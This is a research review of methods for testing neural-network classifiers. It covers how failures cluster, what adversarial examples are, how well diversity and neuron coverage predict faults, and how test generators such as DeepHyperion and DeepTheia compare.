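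The gaze mutants are the clearest exception to the pattern of concentrated failures. Random samples exposed 99% of them, which De Vita and colleagues attribute to the wide variety of unrelated inputs that reveal these mutants. For speech, changing the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) made the networks do worse on 99.9% of the recordings, so any sample would reveal the fault.

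A tester can also collect inputs that reveal a fault without a map, by using DeepGini to pick the inputs on which the network is least certain. When DeepGini selected as many MNIST images as the chosen clusters held, 45% of its images were contributors, compared with 25% of those in the clusters. It exposed 70% of the mutants without using any knowledge of the errors. The failures caused by a planted fault thus seem to be more alike in how uncertain the network is about them than in how the images look.

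### Mutants that the whole test set misses

Some mutants are so close to the original that the full test set doesn't distinguish them. De Vita and colleagues reasoned that a difference confined to one region gets diluted in the overall accuracy, so they searched their maps for regions that could expose these mutants. For MNIST, chosen clusters exposed 93% of them and random samples exposed 4%. The corresponding rates were 84% and 11% for photographs, 80% and 0% for gaze, 69% and 3% for speech, and 67% and 6% for news articles. For steering, no part of the map exposed any of the mutants that the full test set had missed, and these may behave just like the original.

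These figures are probably too high, because the procedure appears to use the same 20 copies of each network both to choose the clusters and to test them. Even if a mutant is exactly as accurate as the original everywhere, its copies will do worse by chance on some images. A procedure that gathers the clusters with the most such images, testing after each addition, has many opportunities to find a "significant" difference. Choosing the clusters with ten copies and testing them with the other ten would remove this problem. Still, the procedure doesn't succeed automatically, since it failed to expose steering mutants and a few others.

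### Different faults in the same cluster

Some clusters expose many mutants. The most frequently chosen MNIST cluster was in the set for 68% of the mutants. The figure was 65% for steering, 57% for gaze, 45% for speech, 39% for news articles and 27% for photographs. A set that exposed a change at one strength often exposed it at other strengths too, but on average it exposed all strengths for only 34% of the kinds of change.

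De Vita and colleagues suggest that some inputs are hard to learn, so almost any damage to the training makes them fail first. A tester with little time could therefore begin with those clusters. Counting faults would be harder, though, because wrong labels and a wrong learning rate can make the same sloppy 5s fail. The tester could not tell from the inputs or their cluster which change was responsible, or whether both were.

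The experiment also cannot show whether ordinary networks have few faults, because DeepCrime planted exactly one fault in each mutant. The experiment doesn't test whether generators revisit the same parts of the input space either, since all the inputs came from existing test sets.

Another map of the same digits produces different groups. De Vita and colleagues also divided MNIST by DeepHyperion's hand-made features, adjusting the grid so that each digit occupied about as many cells as it had clusters in TopoMap, just under 40. The two maps had a similarity of 0.61, where 1 would mean that every group in one map fell entirely within a group in the other. Both maps still had small groups that exposed every mutant tested. With these finer divisions, TopoMap needed only about three images on average to do this, and DeepHyperion needed between four and five.

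The share of inputs needed reflects the map as much as the layout of failures. The same planted faults seem to require 2.5% or 0.03% of the MNIST test images, depending largely on how finely the map is divided. The steering map has only nine clusters, so a figure as low as either of these is almost impossible there.

The paper's other measure of separation, which scores how mixed each group is, has a similar weakness. A score of 0 means that every group consists entirely of failures or entirely of correct answers, and the scores for misclassified digits on TopoMap's map were between 0.03 and 0.14. But a network that misclassified 2% of the images in every group would score 0.04, even though its failures were spread evenly.

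### Failures close to almost any input

A collected test set covers the input space thinly, with perhaps a thousand examples of each digit. Adversarial examples provide evidence about the space much closer to individual inputs. They are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. *Exploring Adversarial Examples* (2018) summarises an early finding that most images a network classifies correctly lie close to similar images that it misclassifies. Gilmer and colleagues found the same for an artificial task in which networks only had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point belonged to. Errors still occurred close to correctly classified points, even though the correct boundary was perfectly clear and training data was plentiful.

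In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested whether adversarial examples might be isolated points that only a guided search could hit, as some researchers first thought. They used two MNIST classifiers and OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. For each network, they made 125 adversarial images by searching for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give a chosen wrong answer. The 125 for OverFeat came from only 25 photographs, each altered towards five different wrong answers.

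They then added random noise to each adversarial image 100 times and recorded the network's answers. The wrong answer disappeared completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the change that had created the adversarial image. If the image were an isolated point, a little noise should usually have restored the correct answer. Stability varied a lot between images. With OverFeat, the noisy copies of an image tended to almost all keep the wrong answer or almost all lose it.

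Adversarial images therefore lie in regions, but the noise test doesn't measure the width of those regions in every direction. The original images withstood even stronger noise, although each had an adversarial image close by. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, random noise is unlikely to point toward that adversarial image.

Later work estimated the number of such directions. According to *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), Tramèr and colleagues found in 2017 that adversarial examples that also fool other networks may fill a connected region with about 25 dimensions. This means there may be about 25 independent ways to alter an image that, alone or combined, can cause such errors. The 2025 paper concludes that testing all the regions that networks share may be infeasible.

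Networks trained for the same task share some of these regions, but training can move or remove them. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites results in which adversarial examples made for ordinary networks failed to fool networks trained on such examples.

If every correctly classified image has a failure region nearby, counting regions by location will give about as many regions as images. But all those regions may come from the same weakness. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), researchers searched for a single change that would make a classifier assign 20 different images of one class to another chosen class. Such changes worked, and they fooled other networks about as often as the original network, or slightly less often. Changes the researchers optimised on a network's inner layers carried over to other networks much less well.

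The 20 failures lie in 20 different places, one beside each image, yet the same alteration causes them all. Grouping them by what the images look like could produce many groups, while grouping them by the alteration would produce one. The weakness behind the failures may be quite simple, even though they look scattered by location.

### Counts that depend on the merging rule

A recent comparison of fuzzers shows how much the number of clusters can depend on the rule for merging failures. In *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which a neural network reads an image and a program reasons about the result. For example, the network may read a handwritten sum for the program to calculate, or the digits of a Sudoku for it to solve.

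The researchers began with inputs that the systems handled correctly and altered them without changing the right answer, for instance by replacing a handwritten digit with another example of the same digit. They tested nine combinations of system and task, with 20 starting inputs per combination, 256 altered versions per input and ten repetitions. Even when the search chose at random which versions to alter further, between 0.6% and 9.6% of the versions failed, depending on the combination. Guided searches raised the failure rate to as much as 27%. These failures do not require carefully optimised pixel noise, which suggests that errors near correctly handled inputs are fairly common in such systems.

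To remove repetitions, Wen and colleagues merged two failures only if they came from the same starting input and had the same wrong output. Within each of these groups, they merged failures with similar activations. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The results for four of the seven search methods they compared on diversity were:

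| Search method | Failures | Pairs of starting input and wrong output | Clusters at 0.95 | Clusters at 0.98 | Clusters at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 14,670 | 5,300 | 5,400 | 5,450 | 5,540 |
| TensorFuzz | 27,940 | 5,610 | 5,910 | 6,210 | 6,590 |
| RCW | 74,506 | 10,719 | 10,982 | 11,508 | 12,021 |
| CSG | 74,003 | 11,311 | 11,659 | 12,058 | 12,638 |

DeepHunter and TensorFuzz are older fuzzers that look for unusual activations. The paper's own methods, RCW and CSG, combine signals such as how close the system is to a wrong answer. The three methods left out of the table had cluster counts between those of DeepHunter and TensorFuzz.

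Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the number of clusters by 3% for DeepHunter, 8% for CSG, 9% for RCW and 12% for TensorFuzz. Wen and colleagues take these small changes as a sign that the result is robust. However, the threshold only affects how failures with the same starting input and wrong output are split. RCW's failures include 10,719 different pairs of starting input and wrong output, so it cannot have fewer clusters than that. In every cell of the table, the number of pairs is at least 85% of the number of clusters. A threshold close enough to 1 would put every distinct failure in its own cluster, so RCW's total could be anything from 10,719 to about 74,500.

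The rule also makes one weakness look like many. If the network tends to read a 7 as a 1, it will give a different wrong total for each of 20 sums containing a 7, which produces at least 20 clusters. A sum with two 7s can have three wrong totals, depending on whether the network misreads one 7, the other or both. Wen and colleagues call the clusters distinct observed behaviours and say that they have not verified separate root causes.

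Density clustering found only 85 to 187 clusters in the misclassified images of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, partly because it can join failures from any number of different images. It also discards isolated failures, whereas Wen and colleagues count each one as a cluster. The totals are not directly comparable, since RCW's 11,508 clusters cover nine combinations and the density clustering total covers a single network, but RCW still averages about 1,280 clusters per combination. The systems and inputs also differ, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the clustering rules.

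The same failures can look concentrated or scattered depending on the clustering rule. Suppose a generator shifts each of 1,000 slanted 7s by a pixel in ten directions and the network reads every version as a 1, for a total of 10,000 failures. Grouping them by starting image and wrong answer gives at least 1,000 clusters, which looks like scatter. Grouping them by true and predicted class gives one cluster. Density clustering might give one or several, depending on how the embedding treats slant and stroke width.

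### Whether failures pile up between certain classes

Inputs can also be grouped by the boundary they lie near. If the network assigns a digit nearly equal probabilities of being a 4 or a 9, the digit lies near the boundary between those classes. With ten classes there are 45 such boundaries. *Multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization to promote neural network retraining* (2021) introduces MCP, which sorts unlabelled test inputs into the areas around these boundaries and selects evenly from all of them. People then label the selected inputs, and the developer retrains the network on them.

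In experiments with three networks and 33 simulated testing situations, retraining on the inputs MCP selected improved the networks significantly more than retraining on inputs selected by competing methods. This supports spreading the labelling effort over many boundaries, but it doesn't show whether the networks' failures were spread as evenly. A few failures at a neglected boundary could improve a network more than another hundred at a crowded one.

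Counts of class pairs can make failures look concentrated on one dataset and scattered on another. The 9,270 digits that LeNet-5 misclassified average at least 103 per pair of true and predicted class, while the 374 pairs found on CIFAR-100 average fewer than 1.4 failures each. This difference would arise even if both networks spread their errors as evenly as possible.

Averages like these also don't show how evenly failures are distributed. One network might have about 103 failures in each of the 90 possible pairs of digits, while another with the same average might have 9,181 in one pair and one in each of the rest. To distinguish them, a study has to report how many failures each pair had before any were selected for labelling. MCP selects evenly across pairs, so counts taken afterwards would make the two networks look much more alike than they are.

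## Statistical studies of test sets: whether diversity predicts faults found

Suppose a tester has 10,000 unlabelled images and can label only 200 of them. Choosing a varied 200 makes sense only if varied sets tend to reveal more faults than repetitive ones. Researchers can check this on images that already have labels by drawing many sets, scoring the diversity of each and counting the faults it reveals. Aghababaeyan and colleagues did this and found a weak but consistent link between diversity and the number of faults. Other researchers think this is the wrong question because a tester should look for failures directly.

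### Random sets scored for diversity and faults

As in their comparison of coverage with geometric diversity, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random sets of test images for each network and set size (100, 200, 300, 400 or 1,000 images). They scored every set for diversity and coverage and counted its faults, meaning the failure clusters with at least one image in the set. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each score and the number of faults. This correlation depends only on how the sets rank. For diversity, it is 1 if the sets rank the same by diversity as by faults, about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and negative if more diverse sets tend to have fewer faults.

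The correlations for four of the networks, from the lowest to the highest across the five set sizes, were:

| Dataset and network | Geometric diversity | Standard deviation | Neuron coverage | Surprise coverage (distance version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.33 | −0.22 to 0.22 | −0.08 to 0.24 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.06 to 0.34 | −0.07 to 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
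| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.06 to 0.26 | −0.06 to 0.24 | −0.25 to 0.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.18 | −0.06 to 0.25 | −0.19 to 0.15 |

All twenty correlations for geometric diversity are positive, and nearly all are statistically significant. The correlations for standard deviation are also positive, but most are not significant.

Coverage scores did not correlate consistently with faults. For LeNet-1, the correlation between neuron boundary coverage and faults was −0.30 in sets of 100 images and 0.32 in sets of 200, both statistically significant. For the ConvNet, the correlation between top-k coverage and faults was 0.36 in sets of 200 and almost exactly zero in sets of 1,000. A real relationship should not reverse or vanish when only the set size changes. The study also calculated 35 coverage correlations per network, so one or two would look significant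 by chance.

### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

With a correlation of 0.3, the sets' diversity ranks account for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in their fault ranks. If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the more diverse of two random sets reveals more faults about 60% of the time, a small advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

Each estimate is also imprecise. With 60 test sets, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.5. But the twenty estimates agree, so it is fairly safe to say that the link is positive, at least when faults are counted this way.

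Using random sets may understate how much diversity helps. All the sets came from the same pool of images, so they were probably about equally diverse, and small differences in diversity can predict only small differences in faults. A tester who deliberately chose varied images would get a much more diverse set, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues did not test this in the study. They also used only ordinary test images, so the correlations may not apply to the output of a test generator, where many inputs can come from one seed.

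### Whether the correlation has another cause

A diverse set might cover more clusters of images in general, whether or not the network fails on them. If the failing images were distributed much like the rest of the test set, the diverse set would then also cover more failure clusters, and we would learn nothing specific about faults from its diversity.

To check for this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the whole test set, including the images that the network classified correctly. They counted how many of these general clusters each earlier random set of up to 400 images covered, and correlated that number with the number of faults. The correlations ran from −0.09 to 0.17 for the ConvNet and from −0.27 to 0.04 for LeNet-5. Only the −0.27 was statistically significant. The alternative explanation requires a positive correlation, so the researchers conclude that it is unlikely.

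With only 60 sets, though, the check would usually miss a true correlation of 0.2. It also requires many general clusters. If the test set formed only about ten, nearly every random set of 100 images would cover all of them, and the count would hardly vary.

A more serious problem is that geometric diversity and the fault clusters are both computed from VGG-16 features. Failing images that lie far apart in those features raise a set's diversity score and are also likely to fall into more clusters, whether or not the clusters correspond to causes. The coverage scores come from the tested network's activations and have no such connection to the clusters, so the comparison favours geometric diversity. Shared features can't fully explain the result, because standard deviation uses them too and predicts faults less well. Clustering the failures by the tested network's features, as Tambon and colleagues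 did, would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated tests that deliberately raised neuron coverage, then examined what else changed. They started with sets of 100 images and altered them with two standard methods for making adversarial examples. One of these methods searches for a small change δ to an image x that makes the network's answer wrong. With the researchers' addition, it minimises

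c · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σₗ D(aₗ, U)

L decreases as the network gets closer to a wrong answer, c sets the weight of L, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The last term is the addition, in which D measures how far the activations aₗ of layer l are from U, an equal spread over the layer's neurons. A larger weight λ therefore favours changes that activate neurons the original image left inactive.

The researchers varied λ from 0 to 100,000 and produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, six that classify digits or photographs and two that steer a car. They measured neuron coverage at four activation thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2, the added term raised coverage by an average of 17% of its original value.

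They then correlated neuron coverage with three properties of the test sets, which gave 64 correlations for each property. They call a correlation weak below 0.3 and strong above 0.7, so by their standard geometric diversity's link with faults is weak or barely moderate. Their own results were:

| Property of the test set | Strong correlations in the hoped-for direction | Correlations in the opposite direction |
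|---|---|---|
| Defects: share of images that the network gets wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness: two automatic scores of how realistic the images are | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Impartiality: how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The impartiality score is based on entropy, like the normalized entropy of failures across clusters. Harel-Canada and colleagues say the score falls because some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushes the network's answers towards those classes. A generator that maximises neuron coverage could therefore produce less varied wrong answers, although coverage is supposed to measure how thoroughly tests exercise the network.

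According to the paper's summary, higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. The results show that coverage is an unreliable guide to defects, but not that it generally reduces them. More than half of the correlations between coverage and defects were weak, and averaged over the networks, seven of the eight combinations of method and threshold had correlations between −0.08 and 0.10. For one photograph classifier, ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59, so higher coverage was associated with more defects.

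The decline is clearer when the test sets are arranged by λ. The altered images fooled the network 65% of the time when λ was 0, 53% when it was 1 and 35% when it was 100,000. Some of this drop would probably occur with any additional goal, because the search then trades some progress towards a wrong answer for progress on the other goal. A control with an irrelevant goal, such as making the images brighter, would show how much of the drop is specific to neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of a test generator, but they don't call it useless.

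### Testing as a search for misclassified inputs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, argue that diversity of any kind is the wrong goal for finding misclassifications. Varied inputs help in testing an ordinary program because they reach different parts of its complicated code, where faults could be anywhere. But a tester looking for one specific kind of error should steer towards it. For example, a data race can occur when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time, so a tool for finding data races should favour inputs that reach code which can run concurrently.

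Wang and colleagues put neural networks in this second category. A network consists of a few simple numerical operations, and the tester has a precise goal, which is to find an input whose highest-scoring class is wrong. The tester can measure how close each input comes to that goal and pursue the closest.

One of their measures is the forward margin score. If x′ is an altered image whose correct class is i, and fⱼ is the score that the network gives to class j, then

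M(x′) = max over j ≠ i of (fⱼ(x′) − fᵢ(x′))

The forward margin score is DeepJanus's margin with the sign reversed, calculated from raw class scores instead of confidences. For example, a rotated 7 that scores 5.0 as a 7 and 4.2 as a 1, its strongest wrong class, would have a margin score of −0.8. If a blurred copy of the same 7 scored 3.9 as a 7 and 2.1 as a 1, its margin score would be −1.8. The tester would continue with the rotated copy because its score is higher. The loss score is a similar measure that uses the error that training is meant to reduce.

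The forward score requires a run of the network on every altered image. The backward margin score estimates the result from the original image x instead. For each wrong class j, it starts from the difference gⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) and adds the effect of the change Δx:

gⱼ(x′) ≈ gⱼ(x) + Δx · ∇gⱼ(x)

The gradient ∇gⱼ(x) gives the rate at which the difference changes with each pixel. After one forward and one backward pass through the network, estimating the score of another altered image takes only a multiplication and an addition. The estimate is accurate only for small changes. The gradient can also be used to choose the alteration. If every pixel may change by at most ε, shifting each one by the full ε in whichever direction raises the score gives the highest estimated score. Standard methods for making adversarial examples use the same kind of step.

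Wang and colleagues tested these scores on eight networks for digits and photographs, using the images in each test set as seeds. They applied seven kinds of natural alteration, such as rotation, blur and changes in brightness, and small pixel distortions, both separately and together. In each round, they ranked the altered versions of an image by a score and started the next round from the top version. The table gives the accuracy of one CIFAR-100 network after five rounds. Its accuracy was 67.73% before the search, and a lower figure means the search found more failures.

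| Score used to choose images | Natural alterations | Small distortions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward margin | 0.01% | 59.97% | 0.01% |
| Backward margin | 13.34% | 3.02% | 5.46% |
| Activation difference, last layer | 0.23% | 67.16% | 0.35% |
| Activation difference, middle layer | 0.77% | 67.60% | 0.80% |
| Neuron coverage | 4.51% | 67.67% | 5.32% |

The last three rows are the diversity scores. Two, from earlier work by Xie and colleagues, measure how much an altered image's activations differ from those of its original. With small distortions, choosing by diversity left the network's accuracy almost unchanged, while the backward margin score reduced it to 3%. A mixed score, which uses the backward estimate for small changes and the forward score for large ones, reduced accuracy to 0.00% when both kinds were available.

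The margin scores also did well without correct labels. In place of those labels, the researchers used the network's answer on the original image and searched for alterations that changed it. On one MNIST network with natural alterations, searching with the forward margin score changed the answer for nearly every image in five rounds. Searching with the activation difference left 1.57% of the answers unchanged when it was measured in the last layer and 8.43% when it was measured in the middle layer.

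### What the directed scores had in their favour

By definition, the forward margin score cannot do worse in the first round than another score used to choose from the same altered images. It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies an image, so if the network misclassifies any of the candidates, one of those ranks first. This makes the score useful to a tester, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a tester with unlimited computing power could run the network on every altered image and collect the failures.

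For small distortions, most of the backward score's large advantage over the diversity scores comes from creating better distortions rather than ranking the same ones better. The researchers used the forward and diversity scores to choose from 140 random distortions, but used the backward score to calculate the most promising distortion directly. Choosing from the random distortions with the forward margin score, which measures closeness to failure exactly, still left accuracy at about 60%.

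With natural alterations, the best diversity score does nearly as well as the top score. On the CIFAR-100 network, accuracies of 0.01% and 0.23% mean that about 1 and 23 of 10,000 images were still classified correctly. The gap was wider elsewhere. For one MNIST network, accuracy after five rounds was 0.0% with the forward margin score, 1.88% with the last-layer activation difference, and 77.66% with neuron coverage. The neuron coverage result supports the doubts of Harel-Canada and colleagues about that measure.

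Unlike geometric diversity, the activation difference compares each altered image with its own original, not with the other failures. A search could turn a thousand 7s into nearly identical slanted 7s and get a high activation difference for every one, if each result was far from its starting image. The experiments therefore do not test whether a varied set of failures is more useful than a repetitive one.

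### Failures or faults

The two research groups largely agree on the facts but measure success differently. In preliminary experiments that they did not publish in full, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between a set's diversity and the share of its images that the network misclassified, which fits the claim that diversity is a poor guide to failures. But they consider that share misleading and count clusters of misclassified images instead, while Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success.

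Each approach can therefore score higher on its own measure. Suppose a tester can label 100 images. A directed method picks 100 that include 80 failures from 10 clusters, and a diversity method picks 100 that include 30 failures from 25 clusters. The directed method has found more failures, but the diversity method has found more presumed faults. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* reports a mild case of this, in which its method ranks inputs well by their likelihood of failing but finds a smaller variety of fault types (pairs of true and predicted classes) than two rival methods.

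In small random sets, though, the number of failures and the number of clusters they cover should be almost the same. The ConvNet misclassifies about 17% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a random set of 100 contains about 17 failures. If these fell evenly over the network's 187 clusters, they would cover about 16 of them. It is hard to see how diversity could predict the number of clusters without also predicting the number of failures. Very uneven clusters might explain some of the difference. Diversity might also correlate weakly with the number of failures, and the preliminary experiments may have been too small to detect it. Comparing only sets with the same number of failures would show whether diversity predicts anything beyond that number.

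Whether to count failures or faults depends on what the tester needs. A failure count requires only labels, while a fault count also relies on clusters that researchers have only partly validated. The directed scores are better for finding out whether a network can fail at all under small distortions. An engineer planning repairs needs to know how many different weaknesses the network has.

Wang and colleagues' experiments partly hide this need because the researchers started searches from every image in the test set. The failures they found were therefore spread over all the classes, whichever score guided the search. With only a few similar seeds, a search guided by a margin score could keep finding the same weakness. The researchers accept a version of this point for fairness testing, where tests drawn from only one group of people would miss errors that affect other groups.

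### Combining the two aims

A tester choosing which images to label cannot calculate their margin scores, since these require the correct class. The selection method DeepGD instead combines the network's uncertainty with geometric diversity. Using only one of these could waste labels, because the most uncertain images may be near-copies of one another, and a highly diverse set may consist mostly of images that the network classifies correctly. *CAFD*, from May 2026, also pursues both aims, using concepts from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Unlike the 512 numbers from VGG-16, these concepts have names, so they may make it easier to say what a group of failures has in common.

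The DeepGD study counts faults with the same kind of clustering as the correlation study. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2024) also use it in *TEASMA*, a method that predicts what share of a network's faults a test set will reveal. If the clusters split or merge the real weaknesses, all three studies share the error, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be. The clustering also favors DeepGD, because DeepGD selects images that are spread out in VGG-16 features and the clusters are built from those same features. Planted faults, like those De Vita and colleagues used, would be a more independent test.

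## Controlled comparisons of test generators

A test generator that always searches where the margin is lowest may return many versions of the same failure. Developers have therefore added mechanisms that spread out the search, and have compared their tools with older ones under equal time budgets. The newer tool usually finds more varied failures, but developers often measure variety with a metric that the tool's search was designed to increase.

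### Mechanisms for spreading out a search

DeepJanus uses the novelty archive described earlier, which rewards inputs for being far from those already stored. Suppose the archive contains a slanted 7 and the search has produced two new 7s, equally close to the frontier. One is at a pixel distance of 0.5 from the stored 7 and the other is at a distance of 4, so the second scores higher and is more likely to survive. The method needs only a way to measure distance between inputs, but an engineer can't tell from that distance how two failures differ.

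DeepHyperion uses illumination search, which tries to fill every cell of a feature map with the worst-behaving input it can find. It picks an occupied cell at random, slightly alters that cell's input, and measures the new input's features to find which cell it belongs in. It places the new input there if the cell is empty or holds an input with a higher margin.

Suppose the cells for boldness are ten light pixels wide, and the map contains a single 5 with 96 light pixels and a margin of 0.9. Three steps might go as follows:

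1. DeepHyperion moves a point on the digit's curve and gets a 5 with 93 light pixels and a margin of 0.6. Both digits belong in the cell for 90 to 99 pixels, so the new one replaces the old one.
2. It alters the new digit and gets one with 88 light pixels and a margin of 0.75. This 5 is further from failing than its parent, but the cell for 80 to 89 pixels is empty, so DeepHyperion keeps it.
3. It happens to pick the 88-pixel digit next, and the altered version has 84 light pixels and a margin of −0.2. The network misreads this digit, which replaces its parent, and the map now has one cell with a failure.

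A search that kept only the digit with the lowest margin would have discarded the digit from the second step that led to this failure.

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, in *CIT4DNN*, spread their tests over the latent variables of a generative model, the hidden numbers from which the model produces an image. Changing one of these numbers might thicken a digit or tilt it. CIT4DNN borrows a method from software testing that covers every combination of values for any few settings at a time. If ten latent variables are each divided into three bands of values, there are 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs of bands from different variables. A single test covers 45 of these pairs, so a few dozen tests can cover them all.

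CIT4DNN can also restrict the search to unusual parts of the latent space. In many generative models, typical images have latent values close to an average, so values further from it give rarer images. A digit that is both very thick and strongly slanted may be rare even if thick digits and slanted digits are each common. According to Dola and colleagues, none of the earlier generators had been used to examine how rare inputs relate to faults.

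LATTE, the generator by Duan and colleagues, also searches a latent space but starts from a seed. It converts both the seed and an anchor, an ordinary image from another class, into latent numbers, then moves the seed's numbers part of the way towards the anchor's. Before turning the result back into an image, it replaces the numbers with the nearest entries in a codebook learned from training images, which should keep the image plausible. Each pair of seed and anchor gives one new image. LATTE first picks the anchor's class uniformly from the classes other than the seed's, so a 4 moves towards 9s, 6s and 0s about equally often.

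BayesWarp, the other generator from June 2026, spreads its search by targeting the wrong classes one after another.

### DeepHyperion against DeepJanus and DLFuzz

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus and the pixel-level fuzzer DLFuzz on a digit classifier with 99.8% accuracy. The starting digits were all 5s, and each tool had 30 runs of one hour. The researchers also tested a simulated car that steers itself along a generated road, with ten runs of ten hours each. A road counts as a failure if the centre of the car leaves its lane. In the driving test, they compared DeepHyperion only with DeepJanus, because DLFuzz can only alter single images.

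DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells on each of the three digit maps, significantly more than either competitor. Its largest lead on a driving map was on the one that plots steering variation against average position in the lane, where it found failures in 53.4 cells on average, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus. Its failures were significantly further apart than those of its competitors on every map except one of the five driving maps.

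As with digits, the gap in the number of cells filled may come mostly from the number of failures each tool reported. On the driving map where DeepHyperion had its largest lead, it reported 183 failures per run, while DeepJanus reported 5.2, enough to fill at most about five cells.

The experiment also gives evidence on whether failures concentrate. For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the share of generated inputs that failed. They marked cells where this share was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%. The digit maps had several groups of marked cells, including one for thin, left-leaning digits.

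For driving, failures formed a clear region on two maps that had the car's average position in the lane as one axis, but not on the map of number of turns against sharpest bend. The same car's failures can therefore look concentrated on one pair of axes and scattered on another. Some of the concentration on the first two maps comes from the choice of axis, because a car that keeps close to the edge of its lane has almost failed already. Engineers would find it more useful if the sharpness of the bends alone had predicted the failures, since that is known before the car sets off.

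### Counting the inputs that DeepJanus discards

DeepJanus reports only the inputs in its final archive, which leaves out many failures found earlier in its search. When Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) evaluated DeepHyperion-CS, a new version of their own tool, in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, they therefore also counted every input that DeepJanus generated.

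On digits, the recount changed little. Both versions of DeepHyperion still had failures in significantly more cells than DeepJanus or DLFuzz, and both were ahead within three minutes. In the driving test, however, DeepJanus now matched DeepHyperion-CS on two of the three maps. The large gap in the first study therefore probably came partly from comparing everything DeepHyperion found with a short list from DeepJanus. How much this comparison contributed is hard to tell, because the driving set-up also changed between the studies.

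AsFault, an older generator of test roads, found almost no failures in the driving test. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that it may be better suited to higher speeds and longer roads.

DeepHyperion-CS differs from the first version in how it picks the input to alter. It gives each input a contribution score:

CS(x) = CC(x) / SC(x)

SC(x) is the number of times the tool has picked x, and CC(x) is the number of times an altered version of x was placed on the map. A digit that the tool has picked four times, with one success, scores 0.25. Inputs that it has never picked score 1, so it is likely to pick them early. The tool favours inputs with high scores in half of its picks and chooses at random in the other half. DeepHyperion-CS also treats all failures beyond a small margin as equally bad. Otherwise it would keep replacing a failure it had already found with a more extreme one in the same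 cell.

The headline results of this study measure three different things.

DeepHyperion-CS found failures in significantly more cells than DeepHyperion on all three digit maps and two of the three driving maps. The largest difference on digits was more than 120 cells, on the map of rotation against discontinuity. The driving results are less certain because the researchers added runs after the first ten, up to twenty, and stopped as soon as the difference between the two versions became significant. Checking repeatedly for significance raises the rate of false positives above the usual 5%. One of the two driving differences was large and the other medium, so the large one is more likely to be real.

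The tool's reported efficiency gain of up to 65% refers to the area under a curve, not to a 65% saving in time. The researchers plotted the number of cells with failures against time, and the area under the tool's curve was 65% larger than that of the second-best tool on the map of rotation against discontinuity. A tool can get a larger area by finding failures earlier or by finding more of them in the end. If it had 1.65 times as many cells as the other tool at every moment, its area would be 65% larger even though both curves had the same shape. On this map the final lead was large, so speed cannot account for the whole figure.

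The figure of up to 200% more cells than the training set counts all filled cells, including those without failures. It comes from the driving map of steering variation against curvature. The training images for that network came from only 20 roads, which can't fill many cells, so a 200% increase is less impressive than it sounds.

The study's comparison of the failures with the training data is more informative. On the digit map of rotation against discontinuity, DeepHyperion-CS found failures in an average of 128 cells that had no training images, and in another 48 where the network had classified every training image correctly. On the driving map with the 200% figure, all 12 or so newly failing cells lay outside the area covered by the training roads. A developer could respond to failures in empty cells by collecting training data for those cells. The failures in the 48 digit cells are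 harder to explain, because the network had been trained on digits with similar values of both features.

### Features taken from a network

DeepHyperion needs people to choose and measure the features, which is difficult for photographs. In *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella present its 2026 successor, DeepTheia, which takes its features from a neural network instead. DeepTheia feeds each image either to the network under test or to VGG-16 and records the activations of a late layer. Principal component analysis reduces these to the two directions in which the images vary most, which become the axes of the map.

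DeepTheia alters images of digits in the same way as DeepHyperion-CS. For photographs, it uses a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The model takes a photograph and a text prompt that names the class, such as "A photo of pizza", and produces a variation of the photograph.

The researchers compared the two tools on digits by the number of filled cells and by how mixed the cells were. If a share p of the inputs in a cell fail and a share q do not, the cell's impurity is

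1 − (p² + q²)

It is 0 if all the inputs in the cell behave alike and 0.5 if half of them fail. The results for the digit 5, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Tool | Axes of the map | Cells filled by test images alone | Cells filled by the tool | Impurity after generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion-CS | discontinuity and boldness | 93 | 269 | 0.070 |
| DeepHyperion-CS | rotation and boldness | 217 | 289 | 0.031 |
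| DeepHyperion-CS | rotation and discontinuity | 88 | 279 | 0.083 |
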